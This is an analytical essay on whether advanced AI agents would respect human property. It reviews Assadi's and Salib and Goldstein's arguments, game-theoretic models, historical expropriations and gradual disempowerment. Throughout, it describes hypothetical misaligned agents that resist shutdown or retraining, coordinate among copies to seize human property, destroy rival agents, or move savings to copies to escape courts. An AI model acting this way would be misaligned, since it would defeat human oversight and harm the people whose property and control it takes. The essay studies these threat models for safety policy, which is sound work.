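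The book supplement is more pessimistic about people's prospects because it is more optimistic about agents' ability to make deals with one another. Agents might inspect one another's minds, or redesign themselves so that others could easily verify their honesty. Humans could not join these deals because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them.

If agents could reliably inspect one another's minds, the protective argument would be weaker, because a plot would be safer to join and the plotters could check that nobody planned to rob other agents afterwards. But they could not check the intentions of more powerful agents that nobody had built yet.

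Copies of the same model might not even need to inspect each other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites research on cooperation between similar agents. If an agent knows that another reasons exactly as it does, it can expect the other to make the same choice. A thousand copies could then all join a plot, or all refuse, without exchanging a message. Assadi thinks it is quite unclear how important such reasoning is.

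Agents would not need perfect coordination to expropriate human property. They would only have to agree on one exception to their property rules, even if they disagreed about almost everything else.

Agents that coordinate poorly could still threaten human property. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview from February 2026, the host Daniel Filan suggests that each agent might have a 0.5 per cent chance of attempting some expropriation. If 200 such agents acted independently, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one would try. After the first breach, the others would have less reason to hold back. Assadi agrees that this is somewhat concerning, but suggests that agents might police one another to protect the system. That would require them to coordinate well enough to stop a thief without being able to coordinate well enough to rob humans together.

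### If humans produce nothing

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) gives other reasons for a powerful AI to spare people, even if it cares nothing about them. If several AIs compete, people can flee from the one that takes too much, so each takes less. A patient AI without rivals takes only part of what people make, because it wants them to keep producing. An AI with no long-term stake in humanity still can't steal goods that don't exist yet. People could threaten to produce only enough to survive, and the AI would then do better to pay in advance.

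All three reasons depend on humans producing something that the AI wants. If agents can make everything more cheaply themselves, people gain no leverage by fleeing or stopping work. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a similar danger from human elites. The institutions that protect ordinary people depend partly on elites needing those people, and advanced AI and robots could end that need.

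Assadi's argument is meant to hold even then, when humans live entirely off their investments. *Give AIs a stake in the future* likewise compares humans to retirees. It says that Americans with six-figure incomes give up roughly 20 per cent of them to support old people, mostly because paying is easier than becoming an outlaw or emigrating. A commenter there replies that groups that lost all their economic power but kept their political power seem rare or nonexistent. Retirees also have votes and working relatives, and workers expect to grow old themselves, whereas AI agents will never become human.

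*Might law save us from uncaring AI* notes that the safety of retirees can't show whether law or kindness protects them. Groups that many people would happily rob, such as criminals and hated minorities, are a better test. The essay suggests that law gives even these groups some protection, but its author had not looked into this extensively.

Filan presses the same point in the AXRP interview. An American can imagine being in an Alaskan's position, but agents that do all the useful work might exclude everyone who does none. Assadi answers with three generations of agents, A, B and C, each more capable than the last. The A agents still work when humans no longer do, but they too will eventually become obsolete and live off their savings. If they help establish that owners who produce nothing lose their property, the B and C agents can later apply that rule to them. The B agents have the same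 reason to protect the A agents.

This is the most original part of Assadi's case, and it gives agents a reason to care about people who have nothing to offer. But it assumes that agents go out of date. Filan points out that developers could design agents to be easy to upgrade, whereas human brains did not evolve that way. Assadi asks why humans could not also receive upgrades, perhaps as digital copies of their brains. Filan also suggests that AI might eventually reach its limits. Assadi replies that social changes could still make some agents obsolete, though he calls this very speculative.

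Two further difficulties remain. Restraint helps the A agents only if the C agents later copy it, and the C agents may decide according to their own interests. Also, if agents knew which generation would be the last, that generation would have no successors to fear, so the generation before it could not expect restraint to protect it. The same reasoning would apply to each earlier generation, back to the first. Uncertainty about when progress will end would prevent this, but it would not deter an agent that expected to be deleted after one job from taking property, since such an agent has no retirement to protect.

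Even agents that never become obsolete may depend on others that do. Filan imagines a workforce in which the strongest agents make up 60 per cent and weaker ones the rest. If the strongest robbed humans, the weaker agents might strike or demand higher pay. Filan notes that the strongest could respond by destroying them and running more copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi thinks the weaker agents could wreck the computers first. He also expects an economy to keep needing small, cheap models for repetitive work, so the strongest agents would have to build replacements. These risks would not deter the strongest agents if the weaker ones felt sure that only humans were at risk.

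### A rule for agents only

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* argues that agents could respect one another's property, take from humans and still trust one another, just as nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen concludes that the farmer is a thief. It also imagines a city where the law gives mice most of the property and all the big decisions, an arrangement that the human residents would not keep for long.

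*Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains why a clear boundary would be dangerous. If everyone can see who belongs to which side, each attacker can expect support from its own side without organising it in secret. The boundary also makes the attack look like a special case, so the attackers have less reason to fear being next. The essay recommends having many kinds of robots and human-robot mixtures under the same laws, with trade and friendships between them.

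Assadi doubts the comparison with animals. In his view, people don't trade with ants because ants can't understand an offer. If they could, people might pay them to clean pipes. He also notes that Amazon doesn't take ice cream from a man selling it on the beach, even though the man doesn't understand Amazon's contracts or software.

Neither example settles whether agents would respect human property. The humans in Assadi's scenario would have nothing to sell, unlike an ant that could clean pipes. The ice cream seller can call police who are independent of Amazon, but if agents also ran the police and the courts, a human owner would have no independent authority to turn to.

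Filan adds that animals do seem to understand not wanting to die, and people kill them anyway. The possibility that a more powerful AI might one day treat people the same way has not stopped them. Assadi responds that animals do not respect such a rule themselves, and that most people have never thought about what an AI might learn from their conduct. Agents, by contrast, will know from the start that more capable agents may follow. *Against Coercion* (2026) also predicts that agents will value legal rights partly as protection against each other.

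*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about whom today's agents treat as outsiders. The researchers split 64 language-model agents into two arbitrary groups. Each agent chose among 13 ways to divide points between two recipients, where giving more to one left less for the other. When both groups consisted of agents, the agents favoured their own. When they learned that everyone in the other group was human, the favouritism disappeared. Wang and colleagues report that it can return when agents doubt that the other party is human.

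This is a reason to doubt that current models automatically side with other AI systems against people. The agents' readiness to split into rival groups also supports Assadi's argument, because an agent that helped rob humans might belong to the next excluded group. But the agents had no property to lose, so fear of being robbed next can't explain their fairness to humans. Wang and colleagues attribute their fairness to a norm about humans that the models had learned, and future agents might not share that norm.

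### What happened to human owners in the past

Under War Communism, from 1918 to 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalised Russian industry without compensation, took food from peasants and tried to eliminate private trade. In the AXRP interview, Assadi says that industrial output fell by 80 per cent, the grain harvest by 40 per cent and urban wages by about two-thirds. The First World War and the civil war caused part of this damage. In 1921 Lenin's government replaced the seizure of grain with a tax and let peasants sell what remained, which suggests that it thought the seizures were discouraging farming.

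The Bolsheviks, however, took from the people who grew the food and ran the factories. A peasant who expected to lose the next harvest had good reason to plant less. Robbing owners who produce nothing would not directly reduce output. The case supports the premise that general insecurity is ruinous, but it doesn't show that taking from one idle group would cause general insecurity.

**American Indian removal.** Assadi contrasts two US policies. Thomas Jefferson wanted Indigenous nations to take up intensive farming so that they would need less land and give up the rest in what Assadi calls a semi-coerced sale. Andrew Jackson's administration broke treaties and forced them west. Assadi argues that Jackson's policy was a mistake even on selfish grounds, because other Indigenous nations stopped trusting the United States and the wars against them became worse. The war to remove the Seminole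 from Florida lasted seven years.

The Cherokee are a hard case for the view that shared institutions protect a weaker group. They had farms, a written constitution and treaties with the federal government. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled in *Worcester v. Georgia* that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee territory. Georgia distributed their land to white citizens by lottery anyway, and in 1838 the US Army drove most of the remaining Cherokee out. Thousands died. White landowners did not generally conclude that their own titles were at risk.

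Assadi considers the British colonisation of Tasmania the most plausible case of total expropriation that benefited those who carried it out. He emphasises the huge technological gap and the lack of a shared property system, and says negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. He infers that a sudden encounter with a separate society of AIs would endanger people more than agents that had developed within the human economy.

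Some negotiation took place even though the Aboriginal Tasmanians had no central authorities. In the early 1830s George Augustus Robinson, acting for the colonial government, travelled among the survivors and persuaded many of them to leave. The government sent them to Flinders Island, where most died, although Aboriginal Tasmanians have descendants today. The Tasmanians could talk to the colonists but could not make them keep an agreement, so Assadi's point that agents can communicate with people is little reassurance.

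American slavery is probably the strongest historical evidence that a society can give one group secure rights and another group none. The United States protected white people's property for generations while its laws treated Black people as property. By 1860, it had almost four million enslaved people. Skin colour gave slaveholders a visible way to separate the two groups, and white people could save and invest without fearing enslavement.

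Those near the boundary were less secure. Kidnappers sold some free Black Americans into slavery, and the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 denied a jury trial to people accused of escaping. Weaker agents and human-AI mixtures could have similar reasons to fear a rule that protected only agents' property, but their fear would protect humans only if those who felt it had enough power to resist the rule. Slavery ended through political opposition and war rather than through respect for property, which slaveholders invoked in their own defence. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire, it compensated the owners.

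Assadi also points to conquerors who left much existing property in place. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule, and he recounts that an adviser persuaded the Mongols to tax Chinese farmers instead of killing them to make room for pasture. But these conquerors needed local people to farm, pay taxes or help them govern. Their restraint fits Thompson's model better than Assadi's, and the same motive would not protect people whose work agents did not need.

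### When each side has the stronger case

Assadi's argument is strongest during a gradual transition, with many competing developers and no agent sure of staying dominant. If agents and people own shares in the same firms and lend to each other, an attack on human owners would also damage many agents' holdings. The argument is also stronger when people own a small share of wealth. In the earlier example, if people held 1 per cent of all wealth, a 2 per cent chance of a general breakdown was enough to deter the agents.

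The critics have the stronger case if one AI dominates, if agents can verify one another's intentions, or if the strongest agents control enforcement and don't expect to be replaced. They may also be right in a world of many imperfect agents if everyone can tell human property from agent property. Taking from humans could then have almost no chance of causing a general breakdown of property rights, so even a 1 per cent gain might tempt agents to do it.

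Some safety measures could make that boundary easier to see. Platforms have good reasons to require agents to identify themselves, since a merchant needs to know who is responsible for an order. But if a register labels every account as human or AI, agents could use it to choose whose property to take. The register could instead record who is responsible for each account and reveal whether the owner is human only when a transaction requires it.

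## The proposal to give AI agents legal property rights

An agent that owns nothing has little reason of its own to defend a property system. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein propose changing this by giving sufficiently capable agents three rights that companies already have: to make contracts, to hold property and to sue those who wrongfully harm them. Their argument is about human safety and doesn't depend on whether agents can suffer.

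### A game in which both sides attack first

The proposal applies to agents that are partly misaligned, with some goals that conflict with what people want. They are also moderately powerful, with some chance of escaping human control but no certainty of winning a fight. A developer has good reason to shut down or retrain such an agent, because a better-aligned replacement would be worth more. The agent can't pursue its goals after a shutdown, so it has reason to resist. If it does, the police and the government will probably side with its owner, which gives the agent a reason to act against people in general. A limited attack would invite a counterattack, so each side would try to disable the other permanently.

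Salib and Goldstein model this as a single game between two players, humans and AIs. In the table, the agents' payoff comes first.

| | People attack | People leave agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| Agents attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| Agents leave people alone | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

Agents get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful if people leave them alone. If people attack, agents get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. People face the same payoffs, so the only Nash equilibrium in this prisoner's dilemma is for both to attack, although both would do better if both stayed peaceful. Salib and Goldstein accept that other payoffs would produce a different game, and chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

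Threatening agents with fines or prosecution would not help, because an agent that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose.

### Why a promise of good treatment is fragile

People could promise not to delete agents or change their goals, while still making them work. Salib and Goldstein model this with a second set of payoffs.

| | People exploit agents | People leave agents alone |
|---|---|---|
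| Agents attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| Agents obey | 1,500 and 3,500 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

Now agents do better to obey people who exploit them, and people do better to exploit agents that obey. This equilibrium is strange because if people became kinder and left the agents alone, the agents would gain by attacking.

It is also fragile. The promise transfers 1,500 of the 5,000 that people would get from a one-sided attack. Agents need more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, and people must keep more than 3,000, so no transfer satisfies both sides if a one-sided attack is worth 4,000 or less.

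Agents would also have reason to doubt the promise, because keeping it makes people poorer. The doubt would grow if people expected agents to become stronger, since people might then prefer to fight early.

### Trade as a reason for peace

A contract not to attack would be no more credible, because the winner of such a war would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce ordinary contracts, such as one in which people give an agent some computing time in return for a new vaccine.

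In Salib and Goldstein's model of one such deal, each side gets 1 if neither performs and 3 if both do. Without courts, a side that cheats gets 5 and its victim gets nothing, so nobody trades. If the victim can sue, both end up with 2 after compensation and legal costs, so a side that cheats gets less than if both had performed. Property rights let the agent keep what it earns, and the right to sue protects its money and machines.

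Each trade earns a side only 3, while a one-sided attack earns 5,000, but the two sides can trade repeatedly and attack only once. After 1,667 trades, each has earned 5,001. If both expect at least that many trades, neither gains by attacking a peaceful partner.

The requirement is stricter than 1,667 trades in total. The model gives an attacker 5,000 whenever it attacks, as if it lost everything it had earned by trading. If an attacker kept those earnings, past trades would not deter it, and each side would always need to expect at least 1,667 more. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that trade must have no known end. If both sides knew which trade would be the last, they would have reason to attack then, and therefore earlier too.

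The model also gives a distant trade the same value as the next one. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally mean more trades were needed, but if the discount is too large, no number is enough. If each trade is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, an endless series is worth only 3,000. For peace to hold, the discount has to be below 0.06 per cent per trade, which is about 20 per cent a year with daily trades but only 0.7 per cent with monthly ones. The payoffs are invented, so these figures are not forecasts, but they show that peace depends on how often the two sides trade and how patient they are.

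Mutual attack also remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking. If lasting trade is worth 5,001, an agent must be 99.9 per cent sure that people will stay peaceful before it prefers trade, but only about 17 per cent sure if trade is worth 10,000. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour granting rights early, before agents become dangerous. People could safely exploit agents that are still weak, so granting them rights instead would be a credible sign that people wanted to trade.

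### Whether agents would keep hiring people

People could at first sell agents land, chips and other resources, but only until the agents had bought what they wanted. To explain why trade would continue after that, Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that you can benefit from hiring someone who is worse at a job than you are if your own time is worth more elsewhere. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her taxes in half an hour, but that would take $500 worth of her time, so she pays an accountant $300 instead.

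Suppose an agent can earn $1,000 from a GPU-hour, and controlling a robot to check some cables would take a tenth of a GPU-hour. The agent gains by hiring a person to check them for anything less than $100. If a better robot needs only a thousandth of a GPU-hour, the agent will pay at most $1. The person may still have a comparative advantage in checking cables but can't live on the wage.

In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Filan (2025) raises this problem and adds that explaining a job to a person might take more effort than doing it. Salib agrees that both could happen. The resource that agents lack also matters. People don't need AI chips to survive, but they do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that agents short of energy might prefer to let people starve.

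### Whether people would keep their promise

Agents would also have to trust people not to confiscate what they earned. Salib and Goldstein expect people to refrain because ruinous taxes would destroy the gains from trade. They point out that governments rarely tax foreign companies or non-citizens so heavily, although neither group can vote.

The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a foreign company can often leave and its home government may retaliate. The model also omits the temptation to seize agents' property once they had saved a great deal and had little more to offer. Salib and Goldstein cite Edward I's expulsion of the Jews from England as one cautionary case. The Crown took over their houses and the debts that others owed them, so their legal right to lend money had not protected them for long.

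Salib and Goldstein argue that granting rights too early is not very risky, because people would probably unite to override those rights if agents did something frightening. This creates a tension in the proposal, because the easier it is for people to withdraw the rights, the less agents can rely on them.

### When one side can win cheaply

As in the guns-and-butter example, both sides have a reason to settle if a war would destroy much of what they are fighting over. But the weaker side may have to accept very little. Suppose agents have a 95 per cent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 2 per cent of all resources. They can expect about 93 per cent by fighting, so they would accept a peaceful division only if it gave them at least that much.

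The proposal fails if agents can win a conflict with people while losing almost nothing, and need nothing from them. Salib and Goldstein say that rights would make no difference to such agents. Their evidence that trade reduces violence comes from more evenly matched groups. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Trade does not guarantee peace even between comparable powers. Britain and Germany traded heavily before the First World War.

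Rights could also help a moderately powerful agent become dominant by letting it save money and buy chips or weapons. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid agents to improve their own abilities without human oversight and require them to record how they use computing power. Once an agent has savings, a court can fine it, which is a milder penalty than deletion.

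### Versions that need no human labour

Assadi's version relies on agents' fear of being the next to lose their property, so it does not require them to hire anyone. He told Filan that people could own almost anything except agents. This avoids the problem of low wages, but agents might still find a way to exclude only people from the property system. Assadi would give rights only to agents whose goals stay consistent across situations, and he did not think giving them to the models of early 2026 made sense.

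Dwarkesh Patel's essay *Give AIs a stake in the future* draws on both arguments. Patel, a podcaster, expects thousands of firms to have a mix of human and AI workers. He thinks agents that rent factories and buy power from people will outgrow any that try to build an economy alone. He also warns against taxing agents at 99 per cent or barring them from work, because either would give them a reason to leave.

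People's head start will matter less as agents acquire factories of their own. One reply to the essay points out that agents could also stay in a legal system they dislike and change it through lawsuits, for example by challenging the taxes that support people.

### Why build an agent that keeps its wages?

Developers now own their models and charge for the work those models do. If agents could refuse tasks and keep their pay, a developer might spend a billion dollars on training and get nothing back. Filan suggested to Salib that the proposal might be a disguised way to pause AI development. He compared it to demands that developers publish their models' weights, which would also make it hard to profit from training. Salib replied that developers might respond to a strict version of the proposal by moving to another country or building systems that didn't qualify for rights.

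Assadi's simplest answer is that developers could train agents to hand over their wages voluntarily. Filan objected that a developer that could do this could probably train agents to do anything else it wanted, so people would hardly need property rights for protection. Assadi replied that the proposal would act as a pause only if alignment turned out to be hard. He also expects later agents' values to drift, and wants property rights to protect people when that happens. But an agent that gives away all its pay accumulates no property, so it would have little to lose by breaking the rules if its values drifted.

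The law could instead guarantee developers part of an agent's income, through a tax or something like a shareholding. Salib suggests 15 or 20 per cent until investors have received 100 times what they put in, a limit modelled on OpenAI's former cap on investors' profits.

Such a share still has to cover the cost of training. Suppose training costs $1 billion and the agent's copies earn $1.5 billion after running costs. An owner would profit by $500 million, but a developer with a 20 per cent share would get only $300 million and lose $700 million. The copies would have to earn more than $5 billion for the developer to profit. A larger share would make more projects worthwhile, but agents would gain less from each trade and so have less reason to stay peaceful. Salib acknowledges that if trade and conflict were almost equally attractive, a tax could make conflict the more attractive option.

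People might also pay for agents because they would be good to trade with, just as everyone gains when somebody invents a cancer treatment. Filan doubts that this would persuade any single company to invest, because most of the benefit would go to others. A government might have more reason to invest.

### Whether wages would reward alignment

Assadi argues that wages would give developers a commercial reason to align their agents, because an agent that shares its developer's goals will hand over more money. Filan counters that the danger of a revolt by agents without rights should already motivate developers to align them, perhaps more strongly.

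Assadi answered that a developer bears only part of that danger. When Virginia's legislators debated whether to abolish slavery after Nat Turner's slave rebellion in 1831, someone compared slaveholding to running a tiger farm, which might profit the owner but endangers the neighbours. With wages, each improvement in alignment would bring the developer more money, and Filan accepted that this was a better incentive.

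But developers who own their agents also profit from aligning them. Salib himself says that an agent that does what OpenAI wants 80 per cent of the time is worth much more than one that does so 70 per cent. Wages would also reward developers only for making agents generous towards them, and an agent could hand over every dollar and still cheat its customers. A compulsory share would make agents profitable to build, but it would further weaken the case that wages make them safer, because the developer receives it whether or not the agent wants to pay.

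### Objections to agents as owners

Salib and Goldstein compare agents to companies, which can own property even though they aren't human. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, expects this analogy to support arguments for AI personhood. He stresses that American law historically reserved personhood rights, such as freedom of speech, for human beings because of beliefs about their created nature. Salib and Goldstein ask for much less than full personhood. They take no firm position on political rights and oppose giving agents broad rights to privacy, self-improvement or reproduction.

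The analogy to companies also has a practical weakness, because an agent that owned itself might leave a court with no person to fine or imprison. A court can often find such a person when a company breaks the law, since people ultimately own and run companies. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, which explores self-ownership for agents that ask for autonomy, concedes that the idea appears risky and would probably be very unpopular.

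Under Salib's proposal, agents would pay for much of the harm they cause, because their developers could no longer control them. Developers might also be liable for careless training. But an agent can pay only if it has money and a court can identify it, and it could spend its savings or transfer them to a copy of itself before anyone sued.

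## How secure property rights could still leave human owners behind

If the law lets agents own property, human owners could end up with a small share of the economy even when agents keep every contract and never steal from people. Agents might save more, bargain better or reach new resources first, and people might lose control of things they still own.

### Faster accumulation

In this example, people start with 90 per cent of all wealth and agents with 10 per cent. Human wealth grows by 2 per cent a year after spending, while agents' wealth grows by 10 per cent.

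| Year | Human wealth | Agents' wealth | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 10 | 110 | 26 | 81% |
| 30 | 163 | 174 | 48% |
| 50 | 242 | 1,174 | 17% |

After 30 years, people are about 81 per cent richer, but they own less than half of all wealth. The same thing would happen if people invested as well as agents, with both earning 10 per cent a year, but people spent 8 per cent of their wealth each year while agents reinvested everything.

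The example assumes that both growth rates stay constant for 50 years, that nobody taxes the agents, and that people own no part of the agents' wealth. The last assumption looks weak because people could buy shares in whatever the agents build, but *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024) explains why this might be hard. Before the Industrial Revolution, landed aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, yet industrialists overtook them, peacefully in many countries. Much of the growth came from new firms that began with a small loan and then paid for their own expansion, so landowners had little chance to buy in.

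Beren adds that even a 1 per cent leak of value to newcomers compounds over time. The effect depends heavily on the leak's size. If the economy doubles and newcomers get 1 per cent of the new wealth that the old owners' capital produces, the old owners' share falls by only half a per cent. If newcomers get half of that wealth, which is closer to Beren's estimate for today's economy, the old owners' share falls to 24 per cent after five doublings.

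In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) doubts that capital can keep growing without limit, because returns normally fall as capital accumulates and fast progress makes last year's machines obsolete. Accumulation stops once returns no longer cover depreciation and the reward savers want for waiting, perhaps 3 to 5 per cent a year. This makes 50 years of 10 per cent growth less plausible, but it might not protect the human share. If returns after depreciation fell to 4 per cent, people who wanted 5 per cent would stop adding to their savings, while agents that would accept 2 per cent would keep saving.

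### Worse bargains

People could also lose a little each time they trade with a better negotiator. The evidence comes from agents that bargain on people's behalf.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain over real cars, electronics and property. The buyer's agent knew the retail price and its user's budget, and the seller's agent knew the retail price and an estimate of the wholesale cost. The baseline was negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models. The researchers then replaced one copy with a weaker model and compared prices in the 39 cases where every pairing of models had reached a deal. Weaker sellers accepted prices 7 to 14 per cent lower, and weaker buyers paid 1 to 2 per cent more. Since the sellers' costs stayed the same, their profit would fall by a larger percentage than their revenue.

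Weaker models also made plain mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its user's budget in about 12 per cent of cases. Some buyers' agents revealed a generous budget early and then paid more than the retail price.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with people's own belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees each got $100 and let Claude agents buy and sell for them. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, but only one led to real exchanges. In two copies, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

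For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. Participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost the same, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 was neutral. Of 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred Haiku's results. The volunteers all worked for one company, and part of the price gap may reflect Opus finding better opportunities. Still, owners who can't tell that they are getting worse deals have no reason to change agents.

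Owners might still get unequal results if everyone had the same model. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), people wrote instructions for their bargaining agents, and results varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves. Some people were better at instructing an agent. Anthropic, however, found no significant benefit from telling agents to bargain aggressively.

A more capable agent does not always exploit its advantages. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents what the other side wanted. The agents understood this but did not reliably get better deals, and opening offers strongly influenced the outcome. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), however, the strongest models reached 98.3 per cent efficiency in supply-chain bargaining when they exchanged only structured offers, compared with 87.7 per cent for basic models.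 When two weak agents bargain, some of the possible gains can therefore go to neither side.

A good selling agent may be an owner's best defence. Zhu and colleagues found that the average discount varied by 14.9 percentage points across seller models when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, compared with 2.6 points across buyer models when GPT-3.5 was the seller. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026), which covers 1,049 games between models, also suggests that the agent holding the resource matters more.

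Bad bargains alone would reduce people's share of wealth slowly. If people trade a fifth of their wealth each year at prices 5 per cent worse than they could have got, they lose 1 per cent of their wealth a year. If human wealth therefore grows at 9 per cent a year and agents' wealth at 10 per cent, people who start with 90 per cent of all wealth still have 85 per cent after 50 years.

People can also hire strong agents. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses proposals to provide everyone with a basic agent, or to let agents deal only with others of similar ability. It says an easy solution is unlikely, but adds that agents could reduce online platforms' power over their users. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) points out that the number of agents matters as well as their quality, because a person with one excellent agent may miss opportunities that a rival with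 a thousand agents finds.

### Faster claiming

Agents could claim unowned resources without taking anything from anyone. Suppose human wealth stays at 90 and agents' existing wealth stays at 10, but unclaimed resources worth 5 appear every year. If agents always claim them first, they will own as much as humans after 16 years, even with no advantage in saving or bargaining.

Minerals in space are one possible case. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming territory there, but a 2015 US law lets American companies own what they extract. This is a form of first possession, and it favours whoever has the most capable robots.

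Human owners could also fall behind if they can't invest in new firms early enough. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) reports that private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. Small investors usually can't buy into such firms while they are growing fastest. If agents start firms and finance them among themselves, most people may not be able to invest until much of the growth is over.

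Racing to claim resources also wastes effort. An auction can reduce both problems. If agents had to pay the full value of 5 for each year's resources, claiming them would make the agents no richer, and a government could share the proceeds among its citizens.

### Keeping the title but losing control

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI system seizing power. People influence these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and also because the institutions need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If AI replaced human workers, institutions would have less need to serve people, and people would have less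 money to influence them with.

Owners could keep full legal title to their property and still have little practical control over it. Suppose a bank's shareholders let an agent run the whole business because banks run by humans decide too slowly and lose customers. The shareholders still receive dividends and can vote to dismiss the agent. But if they can't understand its decisions, and any human replacement would ruin the bank, the vote is of little use. Beren notes that investors already know much less about a company than its managers do, and expects the gap to be wider with AI managers.

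Kulveit and colleagues define relative disempowerment as people staying prosperous but having less and less say in what the economy does. Under absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because agents outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Both can happen in the accumulation example. If the price of land rises in line with total wealth, people are 81 per cent richer after 30 years but can buy only 54 per cent as much land as at the start, and only 19 per cent as much after 50 years. Food and housing need land and energy, so cheap software and entertainment would not make up for this.

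Property rights also depend on a state to enforce them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, as in some countries that live off oil. If police and soldiers were automated, there would also be no officers who could refuse an order. The oil comparison is suggestive, but Norway grew rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably in part because it already was one. Many countries would likewise already have working elections and courts when this transition began.

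The argument describes plausible incentives but does not estimate how strong they are. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. A long pause would give institutions time to adapt.

Some people would not regard a peaceful decline in human control as a disaster. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* argues that such a decline is much less troubling if the agents deserve to shape the future as our children do. That argument would not comfort people who can no longer afford land or food.

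### If people keep the capital

Human owners could also become extremely rich. Beren thinks almost everyone might live far better than today, even as the human share of wealth falls towards zero. Trammell and Patel imagine a future in which humans keep nearly all the capital, but it belongs to only a few of them.

Trammell and Patel start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think this was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer, so accumulating capital lowered its returns and raised wages. If robots can replace the worker, more capital no longer has this effect, and almost all income goes to whoever owns the robots. Restrepo (2025) likewise concludes that labour's share of income would approach zero once computers can do all economically valuable work. Albrecht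 replies that the owners' share could rise a long way and then level off, leaving wages important.

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their assumptions, but rejects the assumption that people remain the main owners. If wealth goes to whoever saves most and invests best, agents built to save and invest should end up with it, provided they can own capital. A law against agents owning property would prevent that, but not the loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because an agent can run a business it doesn't own.

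Taxes could change the result even if agents are allowed to own property. In the accumulation example, an annual tax of 4 per cent on agents' wealth would keep the human share from falling below half, as long as people saved the proceeds. A 2 per cent tax would keep it from falling below a quarter. The share settles at the tax rate divided by the gap in growth rates, which is 8 percentage points in this example.

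Such a tax would be difficult to collect because owners can move their investments abroad. Trammell and Patel consider an investor with equal capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If the investor puts all new money in the other country, that country will have twice as much of the capital as the first in about a decade at a 5 per cent return, or in less than a year at a 100 per cent return. They therefore think a lasting tax on capital would need international agreement.

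They also suggest requiring the rich to spend a minimum share of their wealth, as US foundations must. Applying this rule to agents would reduce their advantage in saving, but Zvi objects that "spending" is hard to define and that the rule could cause enormous waste. Beren would go further and prevent the creation of agents that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves independently. Beren sees little commercial reason to build such agents, although companies might gradually give agents more autonomy.

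### Which people secure rights would protect

Secure property rights do little for people who own almost nothing. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt overall. The richest 1 per cent own 54 per cent of the publicly traded shares that US households hold, and the poorer half own 1 per cent. The average person in the richest 1 per cent therefore owns 2,700 times as much stock as the average person in the poorer half.

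Homes make up about half of the wealth held by the poorer half of the population, and Trammell and Patel expect an ordinary house to gain little from automation. Poor countries could also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to combine imported machinery with their own underused labour.

Equally good investment advice would not correct this. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes the argument that if AI advisers earned everyone the same return, the distribution of wealth would stay roughly as it was when AI took over all work. Trammell and Patel expect wealth to become more unequal, because the rich would still save more and have access to better deals.

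Keeping everyone comfortable might still take only a tiny part of a much larger economy. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* calculates that American billionaires' wealth would have to double 16 times before a gift of 1 per cent of it to people abroad could provide everyone on Earth with the equivalent of $500,000. That would take a long time at ordinary growth rates, but not if the economy doubled every few months.

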